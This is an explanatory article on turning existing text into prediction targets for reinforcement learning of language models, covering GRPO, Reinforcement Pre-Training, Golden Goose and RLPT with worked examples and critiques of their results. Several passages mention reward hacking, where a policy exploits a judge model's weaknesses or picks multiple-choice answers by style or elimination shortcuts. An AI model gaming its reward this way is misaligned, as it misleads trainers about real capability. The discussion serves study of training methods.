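# Turning open-ended text into verifiable prediction targets for reinforcement learning

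## What a prediction target is and why unverifiable tasks need one

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict a large amount of existing writing, then often improve it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code, and much harder for an essay or a story.

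A prediction target is a piece of existing text, anything from a fragment of a word to a whole chapter, that the trainer hides from the model and then uses to score the model's output. This is one way to train a model on unverifiable tasks without anyone having to grade its attempts. It is uncertain whether a model that gets better at predicting what somebody wrote also gets better at reasoning or writing.

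### Probability, log-probability and perplexity

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, the probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

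$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

For any text of normal length, this product is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which is a sum over the tokens. The first stage of training, next-token prediction, adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of the training text.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The probability of the whole text is their product, 1/64 or about 0.016, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.39 − 2.08 = −4.16. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, here exp(4.16/3) = 4, and a lower value means better prediction. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) equivalently defines it as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) interprets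 perplexity as an effective number of choices. In the example, the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking evenly among four tokens at each step.

The model can also write some reasoning before the three tokens. This text is called a chain of thought, or "thought" for short. If each token has a probability of 0.5 given the thought, their total log-probability rises to −2.08 and the perplexity falls to 2. The increase in log-probability, 2.08, is the information gain of the thought.

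A likelihood reward is a reward that rises with the probability of the target text after a thought. Information gain is one version. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm, tests two others: the log-probability of an expert answer given the question and the thought, and the negative of that answer's perplexity. The choice matters because log-probability grows in magnitude with length, while perplexity does not. A 300-token target that repeated the first pattern of probabilities above would have a log-probability of −416 but still have a perplexity of 4.

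### Copying a response and rewarding one

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token training to chosen examples. The trainer collects prompts with good responses and raises the log-probability of each response, token by token. This works well when the response contains everything worth learning, but often it doesn't. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, points out that human-written responses tend to leave out the reflection and checking behind them, so a model that copies them never practises those steps.

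Reinforcement learning does not need a response to copy. The model being trained is called the policy, and each sampled attempt at a prompt is called a rollout. According to Lambert, SFT updates the model on each token of a given text, while this kind of reinforcement learning works on whole responses, moving the model toward better ones and away from worse ones.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the algorithm that DeepSeek used. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. With $r_i$ for the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

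$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take a mathematics problem and four rollouts, of which only the first reaches the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The first rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first rollout, its reasoning included, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. (The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question rather than four.)

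If all four rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025), which proposes reusing older rollouts, identifies this as a weakness of GRPO on tasks that are far too hard or far too easy. A graded reward mostly avoids it. For example, if four thoughts give a target log-probabilities of −4.2, −3.8, −4.0 and −4.0, the advantages are −1.41, +1.41, 0 and 0, so the policy can learn even though no thought has "succeeded". However, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, so gaps a tenth as large would give identical advantages, and GRPO would train just as hard on a difference that is mostly noise.

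### Answers that a program can check

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by comparing an output with a fixed target under a set rule, without judging its quality. In DeepSeek's mathematics training, the policy had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared the contents with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the output. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe that kept the existing reinforcement learning set-up but replaced its learned scoring model with a checking function.

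The results made the approach popular. DeepSeek's first model of this type, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with numerical answers, without SFT. DeepSeek left learned scoring models out of this training because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

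Answers in mathematics and code can be checked because of their form rather than their subject. Somebody has already worked out the solution or written the tests, and the solution is short enough for a rule to recognize. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real exams had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. Reference answers (responses already in the data, which the trainer treats as correct or good) average one word in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. In the paper's test questions, which came from educational websites, they averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on school level.

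A proof cannot be checked by comparing final answers, because the conclusion is already in the question. Comparing the proof with a reference proof does not work either, since two correct proofs may have hardly a sentence in common. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes long-form answers such as proofs as unverifiable data. Models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs, according to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

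Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are the exception, since a computer can check every step. In their survey of reward sources, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) count this among the strongest signals available. They add that the checker cannot confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

An essay or a story has no hidden fact for a better checker to find. Ten essays on one prompt can all be good for different reasons, and readers with different purposes will rank them differently. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to write stories, attributes the difficulty of designing rewards to this lack of a ground-truth answer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) still assumes that open-ended writing has no verifier like those for mathematics and code.

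Trainers therefore use substitutes. A learned reward model is a network that scores responses after training on people's preferences between them. A judge model is a language model that scores responses on how well they match a reference or on general quality. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often specific to one prompt, that a judge model applies to each response.

Judge models can score almost any task, but their scores only approximate quality, and a policy can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. When training R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

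### Hiding part of a text

The alternative is to take an existing text, show the policy one part, let it write, and score its output against the part it has not seen. Almost any text can be split and used this way. Yang and colleagues call such rewards "reference-anchored" because the evidence comes from a stored target rather than from the policy's own confidence or a fresh judgment of each rollout.

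Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already trains on this text through ordinary next-token prediction and uses far less compute, but it can't copy thinking that nobody recorded. A mathematician's written solution or a novelist's next chapter leaves out most of the thinking behind it. Tang and colleagues treat the chain of thought as a latent variable, meaning something unobserved that affects what we observe. Reinforcement learning can sample several thoughts, measure how probable each one makes the real text, and reinforce the ones that helped. The benefit depends on whether the samples include useful thoughts and whether thinking makes that particular text easier to predict, neither of which is guaranteed.

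Methods of this kind differ in three design choices. The trainer decides what to hide, what the policy must produce, and how to score the match. The hidden part may be a single token, a sentence, a chapter or a full reference answer. The policy may have to produce a guess at the hidden text, only a thought, a plan for what comes next, or a complete response of its own. The score may come from an exact-match rule, a count of shared words, a judge model that decides whether two passages mean the same, or the probability of the hidden text. Four combinations give an idea of the range:

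| What the trainer hides | What the policy produces | How the match is scored |
|---|---|---|
| The next token, as in a method named Reinforcement Pre-Training | A thought, then a guess | Exact match |
| The reference answer to a question | A thought | Log-probability of the answer after the thought |
| The next chapter of a novel | A plan for the chapter | How far the plan lowers the chapter's perplexity |
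| A reference poem | A complete poem | Word overlap with the reference |

The choices constrain one another. Exact matching is practical only when the policy has to guess a short target, because no rollout will reproduce a chapter word for word. Likelihood scoring also works for long targets, because the trainer computes the real text's probability under a model and the policy never has to write that text out. But the probability depends on the model that computes it as well as on the policy's thought. And if the policy produces only a thought, training rewards it for making someone else's text more probable, which is different from rewarding it for writing well.

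### Two senses of "verifiable"

Calling a reward verifiable can mean that the comparison with the target is reliable, so that repeating the check or using another competent checker gives the same verdict. Fixed rules meet this standard automatically, and judge models can come close when they have a good reference. Su and colleagues had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge whether responses matched expert-written answers. They measured agreement between the two models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. Kappa exceeded 0.86 on mathematics and 0.88 on college-level questions from many subjects.

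The word can also mean that the target is a valid measure of quality, so that outputs which match it more closely are better. For an arithmetic problem, the two senses nearly coincide, because an answer is correct if it matches the right answer. They still differ slightly if the aim is good reasoning, because a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or through errors that happen to cancel, as Shao and colleagues point out.

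For a poem they come apart completely. In its poetry-writing runs, *SoftmaxGRPO* uses a simple text-similarity reward against a reference:

$$r = 0.6 \times \text{F1} + 0.4 \times \text{ROUGE-L}$$

F1 measures how many words the two texts share, in any order. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is the single line "snow keeps its silver under dark water". A rollout that reads "dark silver keeps under water its snow" is nonsense, but it contains the same seven words, so its F1 is 1. Three of those words keep their original order, so its ROUGE-L is 3/7, and its reward is 0.77 out of 1. A rollout that reads "frost hides coins beneath black rivers" makes sense and has a similar image, but it shares no words with the reference, so its reward is 0. The scores are fully reproducible, but they rank the nonsense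 line above the sensible one.

The example is deliberately extreme, and a better score would treat these two lines more sensibly. But a single target may still cover only part of the range of acceptable answers, a problem Yang and colleagues note for the whole family. A response can differ from the reference because it is bad or because it is good in another way, and similarity alone cannot distinguish the two.

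Under GRPO, a reward can be useful even if it is a poor general measure of quality. The algorithm compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt, so the reward only has to rank those rollouts correctly more often than not. Early in training, a poem that shares words with the reference is probably more likely to be on topic than one that shares none, so rewarding word overlap might help for a while. But the policy gradually writes more of whatever scores well, and a ranking that was roughly right for its early poems may be wrong for its later ones.

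## Hidden text checked by rule: next tokens and multiple-choice gaps

Two methods use targets simple enough for a fixed rule to check. Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), published in June 2025, hides a single token. Golden Goose, from January 2026, hides a longer passage and has the policy choose it from a list.

### How Reinforcement Pre-Training works

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning problem. Each training example is the text of a document up to some position. The prompt contains this text under a heading, with instructions to reason step by step about the most probable next token and then put the answer in a box. It also includes a note that the token may begin with a space, as tokens that start a new word usually do.

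The policy writes eight rollouts for each example, each with a thought and a boxed guess. A program takes the contents of the last box and compares them with the real continuation. Let $y$ be the guess and $x$ the real continuation, both as bytes (the units in which a computer stores characters), and let $l$ be the length of the guess. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = x[1:l] \text{ and } l \in \mathcal{L} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

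Here $x[1:l]$ is the first $l$ bytes of the real continuation, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of lengths that fall on its token boundaries. The researchers call this a prefix matching reward.

Suppose the document continues with " steps to find", and " steps" is one token. The guess " steps" receives a reward of 1. So does " steps to", because it matches the text and stops where a token ends. The guess " step" receives 0 because it stops in the middle of a token, and "steps" without the space receives 0 because its first byte is wrong. Correctly guessing more than one token brings no extra reward. GRPO then converts the eight rewards into advantages and updates the policy on both its thoughts and its guesses.

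Many positions would teach the policy nothing, because all eight rollouts would get a nearly certain token right. The researchers therefore ran a small model with 1.5 billion parameters over the text beforehand and computed the entropy of its predictions, using its 16 likeliest tokens at each position. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. Training skipped the low-entropy positions.

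### What the experiments covered and found

Dong and colleagues' experiments with RPT were much narrower than the use they propose for it, which is scaling reinforcement learning to ordinary web text. The policy started as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reproduce the reasoning of its larger R1 model. The text came from OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. The main run lasted 1,000 steps of 256 positions each, or roughly 256,000 predicted tokens and two million thoughts. For comparison, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, pre-trained models of similar or smaller size on 500 billion tokens.

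The name "Reinforcement Pre-Training" (RPT) is therefore a little misleading. In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the starting model could already reason and follow instructions, and class RPT as "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and the final tuning. Dong and colleagues list the mathematical corpus and starting from a reasoning model as limitations.

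Accuracy was measured on 200 held-out samples from OmniMATH, with token positions grouped by the starting model's entropy. Positions counted as hard if the entropy exceeded 1.5, with thresholds of 1.0 for medium and 0.5 for easy.

| Next-token accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
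| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Most of the rise from 1.41% to 23.75% probably comes from the policy learning an unfamiliar task, since the starting model already scored 20.43% when it predicted directly. Its accuracy when reasoning also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 3.0% to 6.0% across seven versions. The gain over direct prediction, 3.3 points on hard tokens, is the better measure of what reasoning added.

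That gain seems real. In their own run of RPT on the same dataset, Tian and colleagues got 23.03% on hard tokens, against 19.64% for ordinary prediction. But RPT takes a lot of compute, since their model generated 872 tokens on average to predict one.

It is less clear whether RPT makes a model better at anything else. Dong and colleagues gave several models further reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using 256 questions for training and 200 for testing. The starting model went from 51.2% to 52.7%, and the RPT model went from 56.3% to 58.3%. The RPT model kept its lead, but the further training helped both models by about the same amount. The final gap of 5.6 points amounts to about 11 questions, and with only 200 questions each score has a standard error of around 3.5 points.

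Tian and colleagues ran a similar test with 4,096 training questions and 600 test questions, and got the opposite ranking. Their starting model rose from 23.0% to 51.0%, and the RPT model from 23.2% to 48.5%. This doesn't refute the original result, because they were promoting a rival method and allowed much shorter answers. But together the two experiments give little reason to think that RPT reliably prepares a model for later reinforcement learning.

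A third model in the original experiment provides stronger evidence for RPT. Dong and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction, and its score on the mathematics questions fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. Further reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0%. Learning to copy terse written solutions apparently stopped the model from reasoning at length, and RPT avoided this because the policy kept generating its own reasoning.

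When both models reasoned before answering, the RPT model scored 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subjects, and the starting model scored 68.9%. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, they scored 39.0% and 36.1%. The MMLU-Pro subject scores are all multiples of 0.5 points, which would fit 200 questions per subject, or 2,800 in total. Mathematics rose from 86.0% to 91.5%, but economics fell from 81.5% to 78.5%. The paper reports leads of 7 and about 22 points over a 32-billion-parameter model, but its tables give leads of 1.8 and 14.6. The larger model also had to answer without reasoning.

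*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to looped language models, which pass a text through the same layers several times before predicting. The extra thinking happens in the model's internal numbers rather than in written text. The reward is based on log-probabilities rather than an exact match. It is the log-probability of the real token after a given loop, minus the log-probability from a slowly updated copy of the model, with a deduction for using extra loops. On the same 4,428 problems, again with 200 held out, a model with 2.6 billion parameters improved from 34.5% to 38.1% on hard tokens when it used all four loops.

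The model trained with LoopRPT reached 37.2% when it could stop early, compared with 35.2% after the same amount of ordinary training. This gain is only partial evidence for reinforcement learning, because LoopRPT's objective also includes a weighted form of next-token training. Removing that part and an entropy term together lowered accuracy more than any other change tested.

### Guessing one word or reporting the odds

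One of the thoughts that Dong and colleagues print concerns a lesson on calculating the magnitude of a vector. The text breaks off after "go over some", and the policy considers "steps", "examples" and "methods". Suppose that in many texts like this one, the next word is "steps" 40% of the time, "examples" 35% and "methods" 25%. (These percentages are invented.)

If the policy guesses word $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the word occurs with probability $p_i$, the average exact-match reward is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. This is highest when the policy always guesses the most probable word. With a log-probability score, the policy instead reports a probability $q_i$ for each word and receives the logarithm of the one it gave to the word that actually came next. The average is then $\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which is highest when the reported probabilities equal the true ones.

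| Probabilities for "steps", "examples", "methods" | Average exact-match reward | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | −∞ |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | −1.84 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.345 | −1.08 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.333 | −1.10 |

Of the four policies, the one that always guesses "steps" scores best under exact match. It beats even the policy that guesses each of the three words with its true probability. Under the log score, however, always guessing "steps" receives an infinite penalty.

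GRPO weakens this pressure but doesn't reverse it. Suppose seven of the eight rollouts guess "steps" and one guesses "examples". The "examples" rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 if the real word is "examples" and −2.65 if it is "steps". If the real word is "methods", all eight rewards are zero and nothing changes. Since "steps" is a little more common, the average advantage of the "examples" rollout is slightly negative, and over many texts "examples" will disappear from the guesses.

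Ordinary next-token training uses the log score. Wu and colleagues show how closely it is related to exact match. If the policy guesses a token $a$ directly, without a thought, ordinary training on a real token $x$ is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(a) = \begin{cases} 1/\pi(a) & \text{if } a = x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the policy's probability of guessing $a$. A correct guess of a word that the policy chooses 5% of the time earns 20, whereas RPT would give it 1. The larger reward exactly compensates for how rarely the policy makes the guess, so training settles at 40%, 35% and 25%.

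Dong and colleagues also tried giving a wrong guess a small reward equal to the model's own probability for that word. This doesn't help with the problem here, because if the model's probabilities are accurate, "steps" now earns 0.64 on average and "examples" 0.58, which slightly increases the most common word's lead. They found that this and their other variants performed about as well as prefix matching.

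Always naming the most likely word may be harmless if only the guess matters, but rewarding it may also distort the model's reasoning. The model earns the same reward for weighing all three words and settling on "steps" as for inventing a reason why only "steps" could fit. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text about Mary, who works in a hospital with patients and medical staff, that ends "Mary is a". The real next word is "nurse", which the model already prefers to "doctor". They argue that rewarding the match can turn a mild preference into a confident argument that Mary must be a nurse.

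One study tested an exact-match reward in the style of RPT on about 45,000 positions in narrative prose, with two instruction-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both models scored lower after this training than before on all ten reasoning benchmarks. The largest drops for both were on MMLU-Pro, from 58.5% to 46.2% and from 50.5% to 38.6%. A simplified version of the information-gain reward from *RLP* (2025) did much less damage on the same positions, with MMLU-Pro scores of 56.9% and 49.8%. This suggests that the exact-match rule, rather than the switch to fiction, was the main cause of the drops.

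This was a baseline in a paper that proposes a competing method, and neither model had the long-reasoning training that RPT's starting model had. The result is still a reason for caution about extending RPT from mathematics to stories.

A graded score doesn't automatically solve the problem, as the competing method shows. Its basic reward is the probability, without a logarithm, that a separate model assigns to the real word after reading only the thought. The average is again $\sum_i p_i q_i$, which favours certainty about "steps". Shen and colleagues did sometimes see thoughts narrow to a few candidate words during training, and they added a penalty to discourage it.

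However, a sharper distribution doesn't necessarily hurt reasoning. Wu and colleagues changed the pre-training reward so that models put more probability on the real token, and these models did better in later reinforcement learning on mathematics than models with more spread-out predictions. But exact match encourages models to stop giving probability to the alternatives, and these models had not stopped. They still predicted text about as well as normal models, as measured by perplexity.

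### The objection that many continuations are valid

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize the whole approach in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, which introduces PreRL, a method that trains on mathematics problems with checked answers. They argue that text usually has several valid continuations, so a reward based on the single one in the corpus is only a stand-in for verification.

In the example, they are clearly right about individual rewards. "Steps", "examples" and "methods" all make sense, yet even the best possible guesser gets no reward on 60% of the texts, so a zero is poor evidence that a thought was bad.

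A single continuation per text can be enough to learn from. Averaged over many texts, exact match ranks the three words correctly, and the log score recovers all three probabilities, even though each text supplies only one word. Training loses the valid alternatives because of how exact match scores a guess, so a different scoring rule can recover them.

However, no scoring rule can make the choice of word depend on reasoning. A policy that already reports 40%, 35% and 25% has an average score of −1.08, and more reasoning can improve that only if the text contains a clue to which word this author preferred. The entropy filter can't detect this, because entropy can be high either when the model has not yet done a calculation that would settle the answer or when the author had a choice of words. With natural logarithms, the entropy of the example is 1.08, enough to put it in the medium group.

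An example from Tian and colleagues shows the problem in a real mathematics text, an exercise about students who leave a row of seats at random times. The solution begins a sentence about the probability that nobody has to pass anyone else, and the text breaks off at "is the". The RPT model wrote 1,376 tokens, considered "number", "case" and "reciprocal", and chose "same". The real next word was "probability", which is hardly a better continuation. None of this required solving the exercise. If the text had stopped just before the numerical answer, the model would have had to work it out, and only one value would have been correct.

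The objection is therefore weakest where a text states the result of a calculation and strongest in ordinary prose, where trainers most need a substitute for checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) responds by hiding a whole segment of text instead of a single token.

### Choosing the missing passage from a list

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) also checks answers with a fixed rule, but its questions are multiple-choice. To make each question, GPT-5 removed several consecutive steps that were important to the reasoning in a text. It then wrote at least ten "distractors", wrong alternatives meant to be plausible and similar to the removed passage in style and length. The policy sees the text before and after the gap, along with a shuffled list containing the real passage and some of the distractors. It reasons and picks an option, and a program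 checks whether it picked the real passage.

In a chemistry example, the text explains what happens when ammonia is added to copper sulfate. It says that ammonia acts as a weak base and generates hydroxide ions, and the next equation after the gap uses those ions up. The missing step is

$$\mathrm{NH_3 + H_2O \rightleftharpoons NH_4^+ + OH^-}$$

One distractor has ammonia consuming hydroxide, which conflicts with the surrounding text. Another produces an oxide ion where the hydroxide should be.

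The main dataset has more than 700,000 tasks from three collections: mathematics from an olympiad forum, questions from university science textbooks, and programming problems without test cases. Earlier datasets for reinforcement learning left out much of this material, including the proofs and multi-paragraph explanations.

For cybersecurity, the researchers started from raw web pages, which were much noisier. GPT-5 first extracted or summarized a coherent passage of about 100 to 600 words, or returned nothing if the page had no educational value. This produced about 180,000 tasks. When GPT-5 summarizes a page, the hidden passage the policy must predict may be in GPT-5's words instead of the original author's, and any mistake in the summary is treated as correct.

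Some gaps in these pages were easy to fill from context, so the researchers also removed every task that the model to be trained got right in all 16 attempts. They judged that the other collections didn't need this filter.

They then added the new data to the training of two models that had stopped improving on existing data. The figures below are changes in percentage points from that plateau.

| Model and subject | Existing data only | With Golden Goose data |
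|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | +0.63 | +2.71 |
| 1.5B, coding | +0.95 | +2.12 |
| 1.5B, science | +0.13 | +3.48 |
| 4B, mathematics | −1.29 | +2.18 |
| 4B, coding | +0.43 | +2.24 |
| 4B, science | −1.52 | +2.40 |

The gains are modest but consistent. The comparison for the 4B model is not quite even, because it trained for 270 further steps with the new data and only 156 without. Lu and colleagues also report progress on logic puzzles, which the new data did not cover, but the 4B model's score on these was nearly the same with the new data (81.3%) as without it (81.1%).

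In cybersecurity, 100 steps of training raised a 4B model's average on three benchmarks from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from a threat intelligence benchmark, where the score rose by 10.4 points. Scores on the other two rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points.

### What picking an option trains

To fill a gap from a list of options, a policy has to compare each option with the text on both sides and pick the one that fits. It doesn't have to come up with the missing step itself, so the task is closer to checking an argument than to making one. Checking can still require derivation. If two options differ only in a coefficient, the surest way to choose may be to do the calculation.

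The results suggest that some of what the model learns from multiple-choice gaps carries over to writing answers. Scores rose on the mathematics and coding benchmarks, which require the model to produce its own solution. The evidence is weaker for science and cybersecurity because those tests are multiple-choice, so part of the improvement could come from getting better at choosing among options.

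Lu and colleagues also tried having the policy write the missing passage and a judge model compare it with the original. The 1.5B model failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks, tending to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from scratch. These failures reflect that model's ability to follow instructions more than the value of writing the passage, so the experiment doesn't show which form of the task would teach more.

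When multiple-choice gaps had three options, the researchers found that the model mostly took a shortcut, looking for flaws in the alternatives instead of working out what was missing. They moved to nine options, which made elimination harder within a limited response length. More than 70% of the mathematics tasks then produced both successes and failures over 16 attempts, which they took as a sign of useful difficulty. But guessing at random among nine options would produce both on 85% of tasks. The benchmark gains are much better evidence that the model learned something.

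Even with nine options, some distractors are easy to reject without knowing the subject. In the chemistry example, the equation with the oxide ion has five hydrogen atoms on the left and four on the right, so a policy could discard it by counting atoms without knowing anything about ammonia. In a cybersecurity example about an attack on shared directories, one wrong option claims that operations "always degrade" and another that an attacker can block "any file at all". Sweeping claims like these are a well-known sign of a wrong answer in multiple-choice tests.

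Style could also reveal the correct option. In the forum data, a person wrote the correct passage and GPT-5 wrote every distractor, so a policy might learn to pick the option that sounds least like GPT-5. The instruction to match style and length reduces this risk but can't rule it out. One check would be to show a model only the options and see whether it beats the one-in-nine rate of blind guessing. Summarized web pages may be safer because GPT-5 may have written the correct passage as well.

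The objection about valid continuations also applies here, because a distractor may be valid too. In one programming task, C code reserves memory for a five-by-five grid of integers. The original line reserves space for five integers per row, while one distractor reserves space for five pointers, which take up more room on an ordinary 64-bit computer. The distractor wastes memory, but the program still works, and a policy that chose it would receive no reward.

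Such cases may be rare in mathematics and code, where GPT-5 can usually introduce a definite error. But in a story, nine possible next paragraphs could all be plausible, and some might be better than the author's. Only distractors that contradicted the plot or the setting would be clearly wrong, so the policy would learn to spot inconsistencies, which is a small part of writing well.

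## Predicted sentences judged for matching meaning

A fixed rule can check a guessed token or a chosen option, but not whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training data (RLPT), a method from Tencent, hides whole sentences and has a judge model compare each prediction with the real text. Self-Improving Pretraining, from Meta, also has the policy continue existing texts, but its judge can prefer a continuation that differs from the original.

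### How RLPT sets and scores a task

For *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, the researchers split a billion tokens of public web text into 23 million sentences with a standard software toolkit. They dropped sentences shorter than 16 tokens or longer than 256, and those preceded by more than 2,048 tokens. Each of the remaining 9 million sentences became a prediction target. They also tried using a language model to divide texts into reasoning steps, but saw no clear improvement.

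The prompt contains the text before the hidden sentence and an instruction to give the "next most probable sentence". The policy makes eight attempts, each time reasoning step by step and putting its prediction between two tags. A judge model scores each prediction 1 or 0, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, receives only the prediction and the real continuation, so a persuasive chain of thought can't influence the score.

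The September 2025 version of *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* included a second task in which the policy also saw the sentence after the gap, and it added curated mathematics questions and answers to the web text. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 describes neither addition, so its results are better evidence about ordinary text.

### Why the judge accepts a prefix

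At first, a prediction earned a reward only if it meant exactly the same as the next sentence. This failed because sentences hold very different amounts of information. According to the earlier version, one sentence may contain a single formula and another the whole solution to part of a problem. The policy often covered several of the author's sentences in one prediction and received no reward.

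The researchers therefore gave the judge several sentences of the real continuation and had it accept any prediction that paraphrased the beginning of that passage. Suppose a text continues "The total is 26. Half of that is 13." The prediction "The total is 26, so half of it is 13" fails under the strict rule because it includes more than the next sentence, but it passes under this prefix rule.

The prefix rule also makes short predictions safer, because a prediction that paraphrases only the first clause of the next sentence can earn the full reward, and a longer one earns nothing extra. The judge's instructions in the 2026 version partly guard against this by requiring the prediction to keep specific details instead of summarizing them.

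On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the prefix rule raised the training reward and the benchmark scores. It also reduced the share of prompts on which all eight rollouts failed. Such prompts provide no training signal for GRPO. In the paper's charts for this model, however, the average reward stays at roughly 0.1 or below, and about 70% or more of prompts still have no successful rollout.

These two figures imply that the successes were unevenly spread. If every rollout on every prompt had a 10% chance of success, all eight rollouts would fail in only $0.9^8$, or 43%, of groups. The successes must therefore have come mostly from a minority of prompts with predictable next sentences, and most of the text the policy generated gave it no learning signal.

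### A sentence that can be worked out and one that can't

One of the paper's examples is a school problem about palpigrades, which are tiny relatives of spiders. Pupils have to say how many legs a hen, six dogs and seven palpigrades have in total, and their answers are 46, 52, 66, 78 and 82. The solution calls the number of legs on a palpigrade $x$ and writes the total as

$$2 + 6 \cdot 4 + 7x = 7(x + 3) + 5$$

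The text breaks off after the conclusion that the total leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The policy divided all five answers by 7 and found remainders of 4, 3, 3, 1 and 5. It predicted that only Edith, who said 82, is right. In the real next sentence, 82 is also the only number with the right remainder, so only Edith can be right.

This is close to an ideal target, because the policy could hardly have predicted the sentence without doing the arithmetic. But the author still had some choice about what to write next. "We now divide each answer by 7" would also be a good next sentence, but it would probably get no reward because the real text goes straight to the result.

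Stories allow many more plausible next sentences. Shen and colleagues use an unfinished line in which a thunderstorm is approaching and the narrator "rolled up the". Suppose the missing word is "windows" and the policy has to predict the next sentence. The narrator might drive home faster, turn on the radio for a forecast or remember the washing on the line. If the author wrote about the radio, the other two predictions would receive 0, however well they suited the story.

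The prefix rule doesn't solve this problem. The paper justifies the rule partly by pointing out that a text can have many plausible next sentences, but the rule only helps when a prediction differs from the actual text in how much of the same content it includes. A plausible prediction that describes a different event still counts as a mismatch.

Under RLPT, a model will usually learn nothing from a passage like this, because all eight rollouts will fail. If one matches by luck, training reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the guess. The Tencent researchers acknowledge that much web text has little reasoning value and suggest selecting the better parts in future. That would make training more efficient, but it would probably remove most fiction.

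### Gains measured from the right starting point

Before RLPT, each model had a "cold start" of supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 instruction-following examples. The comparison models had the same cold start, then trained on the web text with ordinary next-token prediction. The figures below are average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Model | Original | After cold start | Cold start, then next-token training | Cold start, then RLPT |
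|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.21 | 40.03 | 38.45 | 42.59 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.87 | 58.70 | 56.89 | 61.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.16 | 33.41 | 31.32 | 35.92 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 4.6 points on the 8B model, which is RLPT's lead over next-token training. Part of that lead exists because next-token training lowered the cold-started model's score by 1.8 points. RLPT started from the same model and improved its score by 2.8 points. The main results table leaves out the cold-start scores, which are in the appendix, so RLPT appears to take the 8B model from 42.87 to 61.47, although the cold start supplied 15.8 of those 18.6 points.

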